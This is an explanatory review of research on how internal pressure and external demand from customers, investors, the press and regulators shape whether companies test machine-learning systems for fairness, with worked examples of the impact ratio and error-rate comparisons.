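# How stakeholder demand and organisational pressure affect whether companies test machine-learning systems for fairness

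## What fairness testing is, who can demand it, and how the question has been studied

Fairness testing measures whether a machine-learning system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. Machine-learning systems are programs that derive their rules from past data, and companies use them to screen job applicants, approve loans and support medical decisions. Such a system can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, for instance because the past decisions in its data disadvantaged that group. Companies that test usually start with protected groups, which share a characteristic covered by discrimination law, such as sex, race, age or disability.

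US lenders have run tests of this kind for decades, supervised by financial regulators. Technology companies started much later, mostly without a legal requirement. Whether a given company tests therefore depends a good deal on who wants it to, and on whether its staff get the time and money. Researchers have studied both factors. External demand means that customers, investors, the press, campaigners, courts or regulators request or expect testing. Organisational pressure is the influence of superiors, budgets, deadlines and performance targets on what staff do or leave undone.

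### A worked example

Suppose a hiring model screens 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and selects 600 (60%) from A and 490 (49%) from B. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, here 0.49 / 0.60, or 0.82. American enforcement agencies have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which they treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The model narrowly passes, but it would have failed if it had selected 479 people from group B.

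A gap that passes the test may still not be due to chance. With groups this large, chance alone would produce a difference of 11 percentage points less than once in 100,000 tries. Testers at US lenders, who call the same number the adverse impact ratio, also look at statistical significance, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 people who work in or around American lending.

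The legal idea behind the ratio is disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately burdens a protected group without adequate justification. The hiring model could have no data on applicants' sex and still have a disparate impact on women, for example by favouring an unbroken work history. (Deciding on the basis of sex itself would be a separate wrong, disparate treatment.) A low ratio is evidence of disparate impact but not proof, because the employer can still try to show that the job requires what the model selects for. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is now close to withdrawing the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC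 Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Comparing error rates is a different test. Suppose 500 applicants in each group could do the job, and the model's selections include 450 of them in group A but only 350 in group B. The model has then rejected 10% of the capable applicants in A and 30% of those in B, while the impact ratio is still 0.82.

A team has to choose which fairness tests its model should pass, because the definitions of fairness behind them can conflict. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) describes this conflict, which researchers call the impossibility theorem. In the hiring example, suppose 600 people in group A and 490 in group B could do the job. A model that made no mistakes would select exactly those people, and its impact ratio would be 0.82. To raise the ratio to 1, it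 would have to reject capable people from A or accept incapable people from B. So a report that a company "tested for fairness" doesn't identify which test it ran, and whoever picks the metric has a good deal of influence over the result.

### Four acts that studies often merge

A company that says it does fairness testing may have run a test, acted on the results, published them, or installed software that could run a test. Studies often count these four together, but pressure that leads a company to do one may not lead it to do the others.

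Lending is the clearest example of how a company can test a model for fairness and never change it. Everyone Black and colleagues interviewed at institutions under US fair lending law described a designated unit that checks for discrimination. When a test shows a disparity, many firms search for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well. But an executive may decide that the alternative is not worth its cost and accept the legal risk instead, and one participant recalled modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in a standard performance score as a meaningful loss. Many firms also keep race data, and the tests that use it, away from the people who build the model because they fear a disparate treatment claim, so a builder may learn only that the model has to change and not what is wrong with it.

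Companies can test for fairness without publishing the results. Lenders, for example, document their tests and searches because examiners will ask for them, but this informs the regulator, not the public. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act does require lenders to publish data on individual mortgages, which outsiders can use to look for discriminatory patterns independently of the lender's own tests.

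Installing a fairness toolkit, meaning software that computes fairness metrics or reduces measured disparities, is the weakest evidence of the four. *Bita* (2025), a paper on a conversational assistant for testers, lists more than a dozen such tools, including IBM's AIF360, and notes that adoption remains limited. Using a toolkit also doesn't guarantee a meaningful test. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Balayn and others in which many practitioners applied every metric a toolkit offered without understanding them, then picked among them to argue that the model was fair. Download counts are even less informative, because they don't distinguish a student's experiment from a bank's routine check.

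### Who can ask for a test

Superiors, who are closest to the work, can grant staff, time and credit in performance reviews, or withhold them without forbidding a test. Customers can offer a contract or take their business elsewhere. This leverage matters most for companies that sell models to other companies, because the law may not apply to the seller directly. US fair lending law, for example, binds the lender but not the vendor of a credit score, so the vendor may hear about fairness mainly from its clients. Investors can supply or withdraw capital and vote at shareholder meetings. Journalists and campaigners can offer little except good publicity, but they can also embarrass a company.

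Courts can award damages, but only after someone sues, and rejected applicants seldom know how the model treated anyone else. Applicants have the most at stake in a fairness test, but in this respect they are the worst placed to demand one.

Regulators differ in how they look for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, relies almost entirely on complaints from individuals, whereas financial supervisors can send examiners into a lender's offices even without suspecting a violation. Black and colleagues argue that this difference explains much of lenders' behaviour. The people they interviewed named examinations, well ahead of private lawsuits, as the reason for their fairness work. The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided to drop disparate impact from its main credit regulation,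 so they reflect lenders' practices under stricter rules than today's.

### Who pays and who benefits

The cost of a fairness test falls on one team, now. The benefit is uncertain, comes later, and often goes to somebody else.

In an invented example, a fairness test would use $60,000 of a product team's time, and skipping it would leave the company with a 2% risk of a lawsuit or scandal costing $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000, so the company should test if testing and a cheap repair would remove the risk. But the team pays the $60,000 this quarter and may have to launch late, while there is a 98% chance that nothing happens if it skips the test. If something does happen, the manager who skipped the test may have moved to another job. Neither calculation includes the losses of capable applicants whom the model turned away.

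Practitioners' reports are consistent with this. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe fairness staff who must work within timelines and budgets set by product teams, and leaders who resist fairness work that would cost money or delay a launch. The problem is worse at startups because they focus mostly on survival. Boufaied and colleagues heard similar accounts from 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries, who said fairness often took lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features.

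Fairness testing has two drawbacks that are easy to overlook. First, a company needs to know which group each person belongs to, and many companies do not hold that information or do not want to. Lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, a method that gained acceptance after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described it in a white paper. Second, according to a lawyer who spoke to Black and colleagues, testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk. The risk comes from the results, since a company that has measured a disparity and left it alone is in a more awkward position than one that never tested.

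When external demand works, it does so by changing this calculation. An examiner who visits regularly makes it more likely that a missing test will be discovered, and discovered sooner. A customer who asks for test results before signing brings the benefit of testing into the current quarter. Deng and colleagues similarly distinguish appeals to long-run profit and reputation, which practitioners often try on their leaders, from demand by an actual customer, which has immediate financial consequences. But their two examples of successful customer demand concern explainability (whether people can understand why a system gave its answer), so they don't show whether customers ask for fairness tests with the same effect.

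### What researchers have studied

Much of the research on industry practice covers responsible AI, the industry's umbrella term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety, without isolating fairness testing. The widest survey of that literature is the August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, who read 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners. The field is young, with two of those studies dating from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

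The research also relies mostly on what participants tell researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Another 28 used surveys, with about 200 respondents on average, though survey sizes varied enormously, and 26 used workshops, often combined with interviews. Three studies observed practitioners at work, and two ran controlled experiments.

Deng and colleagues report that fairness testing is more established in studies published since 2023 than in earlier ones. In the earlier studies, many participants had never tested a system for fairness. Those who had were often reacting to a public incident or were enthusiasts acting on their own initiative. Some developers found a bias by chance, and some informal assessments began as office small talk. In the newer studies, Smith and others found dedicated testing pipelines among practitioners who specialise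 in fairness, and Voria and others found that testing had become habitual for some developers, especially where the employer supported learning and toolkits. Teams also now consider possible biases earlier, sometimes while still deciding what problem the model should solve.

The apparent move towards established procedures may partly reflect a change in whom researchers interview. In 2019 there were few fairness specialists to interview. By 2025 there were enough to fill a study, and a sample of specialists will naturally report more testing than a sample of ordinary developers. Vaast best avoids this problem, having gone back in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020. They perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, which is good evidence about attitudes but weaker evidence of how many tests anyone ran. The move is probably real, at least in large companies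 with specialist staff, but its size is unknown.

Findings differ even within regulated industries. The few studies in the review that looked at finance, human resources and healthcare found organisations that formally required fairness testing but rarely supplied the support or expertise to carry it out. Black and colleagues, by contrast, found designated teams and required procedures at every covered lender they heard about. The most likely explanation is that "regulated" covers very different arrangements, and that examiners' checks do more to produce routine testing than a law against discrimination does. The two findings also overlap more than they seem to, since lenders' methods varied widely and many were fairly crude.

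More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Agreement on that scale, from 2019 through 2025, is hard to dismiss, but it comes largely from people who do the work or care about it, and specialists in most corporate functions feel short of staff. The count also covers responsible AI as a whole, so it does not show what share of companies neglect fairness testing.

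The review has other limits. The participants in the studies it covers are mostly Western, and only nine of the papers included anyone from Asia. Few of the studies deal with generative AI, where the output is free text or images and there may be no selection rate to compare. The search for papers ended in August 2025. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company makes the toolkit Fairlearn, and all nine have published studies of the kind under review, so they have expertise but also some stake in how the field is seen. The review also deliberately excludes case studies without human participants and research confined to the public sector, so legal texts and compliance records must come from other sources.

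### What each kind of evidence can show about cause

Interviews are a good way to learn how a company reached a decision, including who raised the issue, who refused the budget and what argument changed a director's mind, but they are poor evidence of what would have happened otherwise. One lender's lawyer told Black and colleagues that the firm would not do its fairness review at all without the legal risk. This is a well-informed belief, but the lawyer has not seen the firm operate without that risk. People who volunteer for such interviews also tend to care about the subject, and most are reluctant to describe their own neglect.

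A survey can estimate how common fairness testing is, provided the sample resembles the companies in question, and can show which factors correlate with it. If companies that report customer demand also report more testing, demand may have caused the tests, large companies may have more of both, or a company known for testing may attract customers who ask about it. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with a single questionnaire. Following the same companies over several years would help, as would asking for proof of the test instead of a yes-or-no answer.

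Experiments can isolate the effect of a demand for fairness testing. A researcher randomly assigns some managers to read that a customer or a superior wants a fairness test, and others to read no such message, so any difference in their choices beyond chance comes from the message. But the choice is usually hypothetical, so a manager who approves a test doesn't bear the consequences, such as a three-week delay before a launch. Only two of 161 studies on responsible AI in general were controlled experiments, so the literature has made little use of the method best suited to the question.

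Records such as published audits, court files and regulators' reports show what companies did without relying on anyone's memory or candour. They are most useful when a rule takes effect on a known date or covers only some firms, because the firms outside the rule then provide a rough comparison. Comparing lending with insurance is harder because the two industries differ in much besides their regulators. A participant in the study by Black and colleagues saw no regular bias testing in insurance and attributed this to the lack of a requirement. Records also tend to capture publication and miss the other three acts, so a company with no audit on its website may have run no test, or may have run one without publishing the result.

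## Interviews on pressure inside the company: superiors, budgets and deadlines

Much of what researchers know about how companies decide whether to run fairness tests comes from interviews with the staff who would run them. These interviews began in earnest in 2019. Many large technology companies have since set up fairness teams, but the obstacles that staff describe have changed little.

### Who controls the time and the money

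*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of commercial product teams. The researchers interviewed 35 people on 25 teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to find out how common the interviewees' problems were. Most interviewees said their employers did not generally reward work on fairness, and interviewees often did it on their own time. In the survey, 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness "a lot" or "a great deal" of priority, while 36% chose "not at all".

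The survey's figures on testing are less reliable, because respondents saw some questions only if their earlier answers made them relevant. Only 26% of the sample, about 70 people, were asked about routine testing. Of those, 23% (roughly 16 people) said their team had fairness metrics to track, and 20% (roughly 14) said it ran automated fairness tests. Of the 63% of the sample who were asked whether their team had ever found a possible fairness problem in its products, almost half said yes. Among those whose teams had found none, 80% suspected there might be undetected problems.

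Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, heard repeatedly about the lack of money for tests because they guided teams through planning a test instead of only asking about past ones. Their 33 participants belonged to ten teams at three technology companies. The researchers interviewed a manager from each team, then held two 90-minute workshops with the team to plan a disaggregated evaluation, which measures a system's performance separately for each demographic group. Seven teams completed the workshops.

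One participant said their team had no budget for further tests that required new data. Another, whose team declined to join the workshops, said a fairness test would not help a manager trying to raise market share, so it was very hard to get one prioritised without clear funding. Several teams said their leaders wanted evidence that a system treated groups differently before they would pay for a test, but the teams needed the test to get that evidence.

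The workshops were two to six weeks apart, and the researchers encouraged each team to keep planning in between. When asked at the second workshop, the teams all said they had not discussed the plan since the first, although some had other fairness work under way. The participants were volunteers and had already half-finished a plan, so lack of interest is not the most likely explanation.

Superiors also decide whose advice a product team has to follow. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) is based on 2022 interviews with 11 people who build recommender systems, the programs that choose which products, posts or videos a user sees. The participants worked at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. All 11 said their company had a fairness team, but most could decide for themselves whether to act on its feedback. One participant would normally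 remove a single input from a model if the fairness team asked, but anything that required a lot of work needed "another broader discussion".

The same engineers responded differently to legal teams than to the fairness team. When the lawyers said no, the engineers treated the decision as final, knew the reasons for it and didn't resent it. One wished the fairness team had guidelines as clear as the lawyers'. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to clear rules and to the lawyers' involvement from the start of a project. Authority probably matters too, since a product team can overrule a fairness specialist much more easily than a lawyer.

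### Launch dates

In 2020 Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. They found that the pressure to ship products quickly conflicted with the slower pace of fairness work. They thought a checklist could help by turning ad hoc habits into a formal process that people who cared about fairness could point to.

For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people working on four AI projects at a South American software company with 1,200 employees in June and July 2024. The projects included a sign-language translator and a facial recognition system. Some participants said pressure for quick results had kept them from looking into possible bias in depth, and one said there was not enough time to test every variation of a scenario. Data scientists and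 programmers did most of the checking, with little help from the company's dedicated testers.

It is also unclear how much of the testing compared groups. Participants in the study by de Souza Santos and colleagues named accuracy, precision and recall among their measures. These describe a model's overall performance and reveal differences between groups only if the team calculates them separately for each group. One participant pointed out that accuracy can hide a model's real performance when the data are unbalanced. A team in a hurry can easily report good accuracy and mistakenly believe that it has tested for fairness.

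Boufaied and colleagues interviewed practitioners about projects in many countries. These practitioners also described deadlines taking priority over fairness, so the pattern is not limited to one company or to Silicon Valley.

Deadlines can also push fairness testing to the end of a project. In the companies that Yan and colleagues studied, the fairness team typically joined only once the model was running with real users. By then the team had missed months of discussion, and it sometimes commented on designs that the engineers had already replaced. The engineers were on call to keep the system running and treated that as more urgent than a fairness problem.

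The launch schedule is only part of the reason for late testing. A recommender influences what people click on, so old data can't fully show how users will respond to a new version. Some fairness problems therefore appear only after launch, even if managers allow more time for testing. Yan and colleagues contrast recommenders with most predictive systems, which a team can often test on historical data. Late testing is therefore harder to excuse for a hiring model than for a video feed.

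### What staff get credit for

People might make time for fairness tests if testing helped their careers. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) and found that companies' incentives often worked against responsible AI. They also saw early signs of a shift towards assessing systems before harm occurred.

In a later study by Yan and colleagues, all 11 participants spent 10% or less of their time on fairness and more than half on building and checking models. Yet all of them felt explicitly required to assess and improve fairness, so a formal duty does not guarantee much time for the work. Most were neutral about having more time. One would have liked more but accepted the current split because work on the metrics the organisation considered important had more impact. Another said a previous employer's platform had not done enough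 harm to justify spending half the team's time on fairness.

For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 experts on machine-learning fairness from academia and industry. Smith's doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), gives a longer account of the same interviews. One participant said their colleagues all believed that fairness was the right thing to do but also had a lot of other work, some of which would get them promoted. In this account, nobody opposes fairness testing, but each person always has something more useful to do.

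### Lost knowledge and personal risk

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues examined people whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They found that technology companies reorganised their teams so often that these workers struggled to keep the knowledge and relationships their job depended on. A specialist may spend months winning over a product manager and then have to start again with the manager's successor.

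A departure can do so much damage because people take undocumented knowledge with them, and later studies found gaps in how companies document fairness work. About half of the participants in the study by Yan and colleagues had trouble reusing fairness metrics that their own company had already developed. One could not tell whether the old code was safe to use because no documents explained it. In a typical project, the teams wrote more than five new metrics. In the study by Boufaied and colleagues, ten of the 26 practitioners reported no official documentation of fairness requirements, and one said that everything happened through internal meetings. Neither study identifies reorganisations as the cause of these gaps.

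Because fairness work depends on individuals, it is risky for them. In the 2020 checklist study, practitioners thought that raising fairness concerns could harm them socially and hurt their chances of promotion. Ali and colleagues found that people took a great personal risk when they raised ethical issues, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. In the workshops that Madaio and colleagues ran, one participant said that everyone sees what happens to ethics teams when they hurt a company's interests. The researchers took this as a reference to Google's firing of the leaders of its AI ethics research team.

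None of these studies shows how often employers punish someone for asking for a test. They may rarely need to, since one well-known case can silence people at other companies. The risk of punishment may also have fallen where fairness is part of the job description, as it was for the engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed, but those engineers mostly did routine work and were not trying to stop a launch.

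### Small firms

Most of this research concerns very large companies. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) instead draws on interviews with 17 people from organisations such as startups, companies outside the technology industry and public bodies. These organisations had fewer resources and no in-house research team to ask for help, and some had to worry about survival.

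There is little later evidence on small firms. The company that de Souza Santos and colleagues studied is not small. Most of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees worked in teams of 4 to 12, but the researchers did not systematically record company size.

Small firms clearly lack staff, but their lack of data may be less unusual, because large companies struggle with that too. Holstein and colleagues interviewed someone working on automated hiring whose team had built a tool to estimate people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided it was too unreliable to use. Other teams had tried to work with demographic data for whole regions or organisations, but soon gave up because they lacked time and people. At the companies in the 2022 workshops, privacy rules kept teams from collecting the demographic data that a fairness test needs. Some considered asking their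 own colleagues for data instead, though one participant objected that this would cover only people who "type like us, talk like us".

### Which groups and markets a test covers

A team that gets time for a test still has to choose which groups to compare. Madaio and colleagues ran workshops in which each team named many more affected groups than one test could cover, and ranking those groups provoked more discussion than any other step.

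Several participants wanted to start with the worst harm. But most teams had no routine way of talking to the people affected unless those people were customers or users, so the teams had to guess how bad each harm was. Some participants proposed multiplying the severity of a harm by the number of people in the group. Suppose a dictation program causes minor trouble, scored as 1, for a million people in one group and serious trouble, scored as 20, for 20,000 people in another. The totals are 1,000,000 and 400,000, so the larger group comes first, although each of its members suffers far less.

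Three of the seven teams also considered prioritising problems that were easy to fix. A participant from a text prediction team gave the example of British English speakers, for whom the team could improve the system quickly. Madaio and colleagues comment that these speakers are unlikely to get especially bad results and are not a group that AI systems typically marginalise.

Fear of bad publicity had a somewhat different effect, in one case favouring a group that really was at risk. One participant asked how much bad press the company would get if the system worked poorly for a particular group, and ranked speakers of African American English above speakers of British English on both harm and publicity. But this fear doesn't help people who rarely use social media or whose complaints don't spread.

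The market was the most systematic influence. On almost every team, participants described "tiers" of countries or languages that determined where a product launched first. A product might start in English in the United States and Canada, then move to other languages in order of business opportunity. Launches did not appear to depend on fairness tests. One manager, told to support all the languages at once and ship faster, compared this to driving with the accelerator pressed to the floor. Another worried that speakers of a third-tier language might get a useful feature two years late and fall further behind.

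Madaio and colleagues argue that fairness tests may come to follow the same order. A group in a low-tier market then waits longer for the product and may receive one that nobody has tested for people like them. The teams also lacked the knowledge to add the missing tests quickly. One participant was responsible for languages that nobody on the team knew well, and had no guidance on what harm a bad prediction in those languages could do.

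A paying customer can even decide what the test measures. One team built a fraud detection system for money-transfer companies. The companies wanted a looser model because a strict one, though it would catch more fraud, would wrongly flag more honest people. Those who wanted strict detection resisted, and the dispute nearly became a "literal fight". The team eventually gave in to the commercial side, and its manager said the customer defines the best metric. No one consulted the people whose transfers the system might wrongly block, though their interests may have matched the companies' in this case.

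Participants wanted their companies to issue a central list of groups that every team had to consider, which would at least make omissions visible. Madaio and colleagues doubt that a list would solve the problem, because the same business priorities would shape it. A company may also lack the budget to test for everything on its list. One expert in Smith's study had a standard set of 12 to 15 characteristics and wanted to test every product feature against all of them, but picked the few that seemed likely to yield the most for the money.

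### Settling for a workable test

Companies do test for fairness under this pressure, but Smith and colleagues identify three constraints on the work: it competes with other interests, the people who do it lack power and access to what they need, and they have to win their leaders' support. The result is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting a satisfactory option when finding the best one would take more time or information than people have.

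In Smith's longer account, several practitioners looked for the fairest model that kept a business metric, such as product usage, within a fixed distance of its current value. They set no target for fairness itself. In an invented example, the current model scores 100 on usage and has a gap of 12 percentage points between two groups. Model B scores 99.6 with a gap of 7 points, and model C scores 98.9 with a gap of 3. If the company accepts a usage loss of at most half a point, the team must choose B. If the company instead rules out any gap above 5 points and then looks for the highest usage, the team will choose C.

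Much depends on the size of the permitted loss, and the fairness team may have little say in it. Smith suggests that in an ideal world a company might set the limit on fairness and let the business metric adjust. The practitioners did the opposite because their companies would accept it.

Missing data led to other compromises. Evaluators who did not know users' race or sex sometimes measured inequality across the whole platform with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets an equal share and approaches 1 when one person gets nearly everything. On a music service, it could show that a few artists get most of the listeners, but it could not show whether women get fewer than men because it does not compare groups. One team set up test accounts for imaginary users, such as a nurse in Bangladesh, to see what the system would recommend to them. The participant who described this knew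 it was no substitute for asking real nurses, but companies may be reluctant to show unreleased products to outsiders.

Smith nevertheless defends such tests, because no measurement can capture every way a system might be unfair, and a practitioner who waits for a perfect one will never start. A simple metric is easier to explain to an executive, and once it has won support, practitioners can replace it with a better one. Several participants also saw a test as a way to start a conversation about a possible problem, and a rough number may be enough for that.

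This is a reasonable defence of a company's first test, but a weaker defence of its tenth if the company has never moved beyond the metric that was easiest to explain. A rough test can also do harm by leading people to believe a system is fair without good evidence. Some of the shortcuts also shift the burden to users. Some participants waited for complaints on social media before deciding what to test, which, as Smith acknowledges, means somebody has to suffer the problem first.

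Some of the experts suggested cheap ways to tell a useful rough test from a useless one. An evaluator can write down in plain English what a rise in the metric would mean for a person affected by the system, then look for ways the metric could improve while the actual goal did not. On the music service, for instance, the Gini coefficient might fall because listeners moved from a few famous men to many obscure ones. Review by skilled people is more reliable, but one participant called it expensive and slow. The experts judged that these imperfect tests were better than no test, but the study did not measure whether the systems became fairer.

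### Who talked to the researchers

Several of these studies sought out people with a particular interest in fairness. Holstein and colleagues approached teams whose products had received bad press over bias, and they warn that their interviewees may be unusually motivated. Madaio and colleagues recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, and the participants in Smith's study were specialists.

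Such samples may make testing look more common than it is, or make a normal budget decision look like neglect. People who declined to take part add to the uncertainty. Many of the people Holstein and colleagues approached feared that their company's name would leak to the press, and those at companies with something to hide have more reason to worry about that.

The engineers in the study by Yan and colleagues mainly built recommenders, so they had less reason than fairness advocates to complain that fairness gets too little attention. Most did not complain, yet they reported spending very little time on fairness. Their accounts make it less likely that reports of its low priority merely reflect its advocates' complaints, though eleven people are too few to establish how much time engineers in general spend on it.

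Participants can also be wrong about their own employers. Most were engineers, data scientists or product managers, who know that a fairness test wasn't funded but not always why. A director may have weighed the test against something more urgent, or may never have heard of the request. The studies rarely include the superior's account of the same decision, and without it an interviewer can't tell which happened.

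The agreement between studies is somewhat less impressive because several of them share researchers. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research co-wrote the 2019 study and both of Madaio's earlier ones. Madaio also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Smith, and Ronnie de Souza Santos worked on both of the 2025 software engineering studies. Researchers may ask again about what they found last time. The study by Yan and colleagues shares no authors with these, which is another reason to take it seriously.

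A bigger gap is that few of the companies studied are required to test. Madaio and colleagues asked for research on practitioners whose organisations require disaggregated evaluations, since their own participants' work was voluntary. The closest equivalent is Black and colleagues' study of American lenders, where budgets and deadlines had not stopped the covered institutions from testing.

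## Interviews on demand from outside: customers, investors, the press and regulators

Product teams often lack the time and money for fairness tests, and the superiors who could grant both usually have other priorities. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked what had changed those priorities. Between July and September 2023 they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies, in industries that included finance, health care, hiring and entertainment. All 16 helped set their company's responsible AI priorities or knew how they were set, and half worked for companies with more than 50,000 employees. Two of the three researchers worked for a company in the responsible AI business. The team recruited partly through personal networks, so the participants probably cared more about the subject than most of their colleagues did.

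The researchers used "responsible AI" to cover fair machine learning, AI ethics and algorithmic bias, so most of their findings don't show that a company tested for fairness. One participant, at a large manufacturer, did discuss these topics separately. Awareness of fairness and privacy was already high there, and the participant got "great traction" for bias testing but found accountability, transparency and effects on workers harder to promote. This one person's experience suggests that public attention may help fairness testing more than it helps the rest of responsible AI.

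### The press

All 16 participants named fear of bad press as a major motive. Six said it was useful to keep a list of other companies' public failures ready, and one called this the most effective argument they had. Some found their examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. A scandal at one company can thus help secure funding for a fairness test at another. A study of only companies with their own scandals would miss this effect.

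Fear of the press can also lead companies to do damage control without testing their systems for fairness. Deng and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Metcalf and others in which companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. Wang and colleagues' interviews are good evidence of which arguments persuade executives, but they rarely show what the company did with the money afterwards.

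Good press had much less influence, which is not surprising because a hiring model that treats everyone equally is not very newsworthy. The one notable exception was a public ethics award, which a participant said had motivated the company to live up to it.

Ten participants said that growing awareness of AI's harms had made it easier to win support inside the company, but one thought in 2023 that responsible AI was already becoming less fashionable. Generative AI drew more attention to possible harms but also made companies more eager to launch products, and one participant said the second effect was stronger.

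### Customers and procurement

Thirteen of the 16 participants mentioned customers, whose opinion seemed to matter most in finance and health care. A participant from a bank said people would trust the bank less if it damaged its brand. Another participant, at a small hiring company, expected to win no customers without the trust of underserved communities and of small firms that "cannot afford to have bias in their systems". The study offers no clearer evidence of customers wanting fairness in the product itself.

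Wang and colleagues counted both consumers and business clients as customers, but the two have very different leverage. A consumer who is refused a loan sees only that decision, while a business buying a hiring system can ask for error rates by group before it signs the contract, if it knows that such figures exist and what they mean.

Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 early-stage AI start-ups in the United States, who said that most investors and clients lacked the technical background to judge their products. One entrepreneur said that accuracy had to be 90% or above. If a model fell short, the company could switch from top-3 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct when it is among the model's three best guesses, to top-5 accuracy, and so show the customer a score in the nineties without changing the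 model.

Winecoff and Watkins worry that investors and clients may adopt the four-fifths rule as a target without considering whether it suits the product. The hiring model in the earlier example would pass, because its impact ratio of 0.82 is above the rule's threshold of 0.8, even though it rejected three times as many capable applicants from one group as from the other.

Customers who lack the expertise to judge test results can rely partly on official approval instead. One entrepreneur said customers were "much more receptive to the FDA stamp than they are to stats" (the US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, approves medical devices). A regulator that checked fairness tests might also increase customer demand for them, because buyers could simply ask for its approval.

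There is less evidence about the staff who buy AI systems for large organisations. Deng and colleagues report that several studies from 2024 and 2025 found leading firms adding responsible AI criteria to their procurement rules, but they list procurement staff among the groups researchers have studied too little. It is hard to tell from the literature they reviewed, which ends in August 2025, whether buyers ask for fairness test results or accept a general assurance.

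A vendor that wants to run a bias test may lack the data for it. Deng and colleagues describe supply chains in which one company provides an AI service, another builds an application on top of it, and only the second holds the sensitive data that the test requires. They cite Cobbe and others (2023), who call the resulting lack of visibility an "accountability horizon". A purchase contract could settle who supplies the data and who runs the test, provided someone raises the issue before signing.

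### Investors

The start-up interviews contain little evidence that investors asked for fairness tests. Investors influenced the founders mainly through what they rewarded. Two founders presented the scientific merits of their technology, and investors dismissed it as a "science project" or a "high school project".

The founder who heard "science project" had also trained and tested models on varied data to make them work in more situations, and found that this hurt the company's credibility because competitors with more uniform data could report higher accuracy. The founder was talking about variety in general, but the same can happen with demographic groups. Suppose two start-ups have identical models that are right 96% of the time for group A and 88% of the time for group B. One tests only on group A and reports 96%. The other tests on equal numbers from both groups and reports 92%. An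 investor who compares the headline figures will prefer the first company, although the second has done the more useful test.

Racial bias came up repeatedly in these interviews. Three entrepreneurs said their companies had designed their algorithms to work equally well across demographic groups. Several saw a commercial reason to do so, since a product for international clients and diverse users has to work for all of them. Others knew about racial bias but thought race was irrelevant to their models, or that bias was a priority only in fields such as health care and finance. Winecoff and Watkins report what the founders designed and believed, but say little about how they tested for fairness.

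Founders could sometimes choose their investors. One looked for backers who would accept lower sales for the sake of the company's values, and had turned down client requests that the company was not comfortable with. Several avoided venture capital and raised money through crowdfunding, which gave investors less control. But a start-up that is running out of money can't be so selective, and one founder admitted that being able to decline money was a luxury.

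Accounts from the larger companies also suggest that the need for capital matters. One participant in the study by Wang and colleagues said that start-ups that were not raising money had more room to pursue social goals. Two participants said outside grants had paid for longer work on fairness and equity, and five said they had more resources for such work when the market was good.

Auditors gave a similar account. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 people who review companies' AI systems or their management of AI. The auditors agreed much less about the influence of investors and corporate boards than about the influence of regulators. But neither they nor the founders had direct knowledge of investors' reasoning, and some investors may ask about fairness in meetings that auditors never hear about.

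### Laws in force

Nearly all participants in Wang and colleagues' study named legal compliance as a reason for responsible AI work, and one put a company's potential liability at billions of dollars. The auditors interviewed by Schiff and colleagues put even more weight on the law. Of 324 interview passages about motives, 104 mentioned regulation and 69 mentioned reputation. These counts measure how often the auditors talked about each motive, not how many clients had it, since one auditor could contribute a dozen passages.

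The auditors came from 23 organisations in seven countries, and 18 of those organisations audited other companies. They had a commercial interest in believing that regulation would bring in clients. They also mostly saw companies that had already decided to have an audit, so they knew less about what would persuade other companies to have one.

The auditors' work was closer to fairness testing than most of what is called responsible AI. When they examined a model, they most often ran disparate impact analyses and other fairness tests. One auditor enjoyed being able to tell a client that removing 20 inputs and adjusting some settings had produced a model with far less disparate impact. But when fairness and performance conflicted, the client usually decided which version to use. Fear of regulators had prompted these tests, but almost all the reports were for internal readers, so the public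 seldom learned the results.

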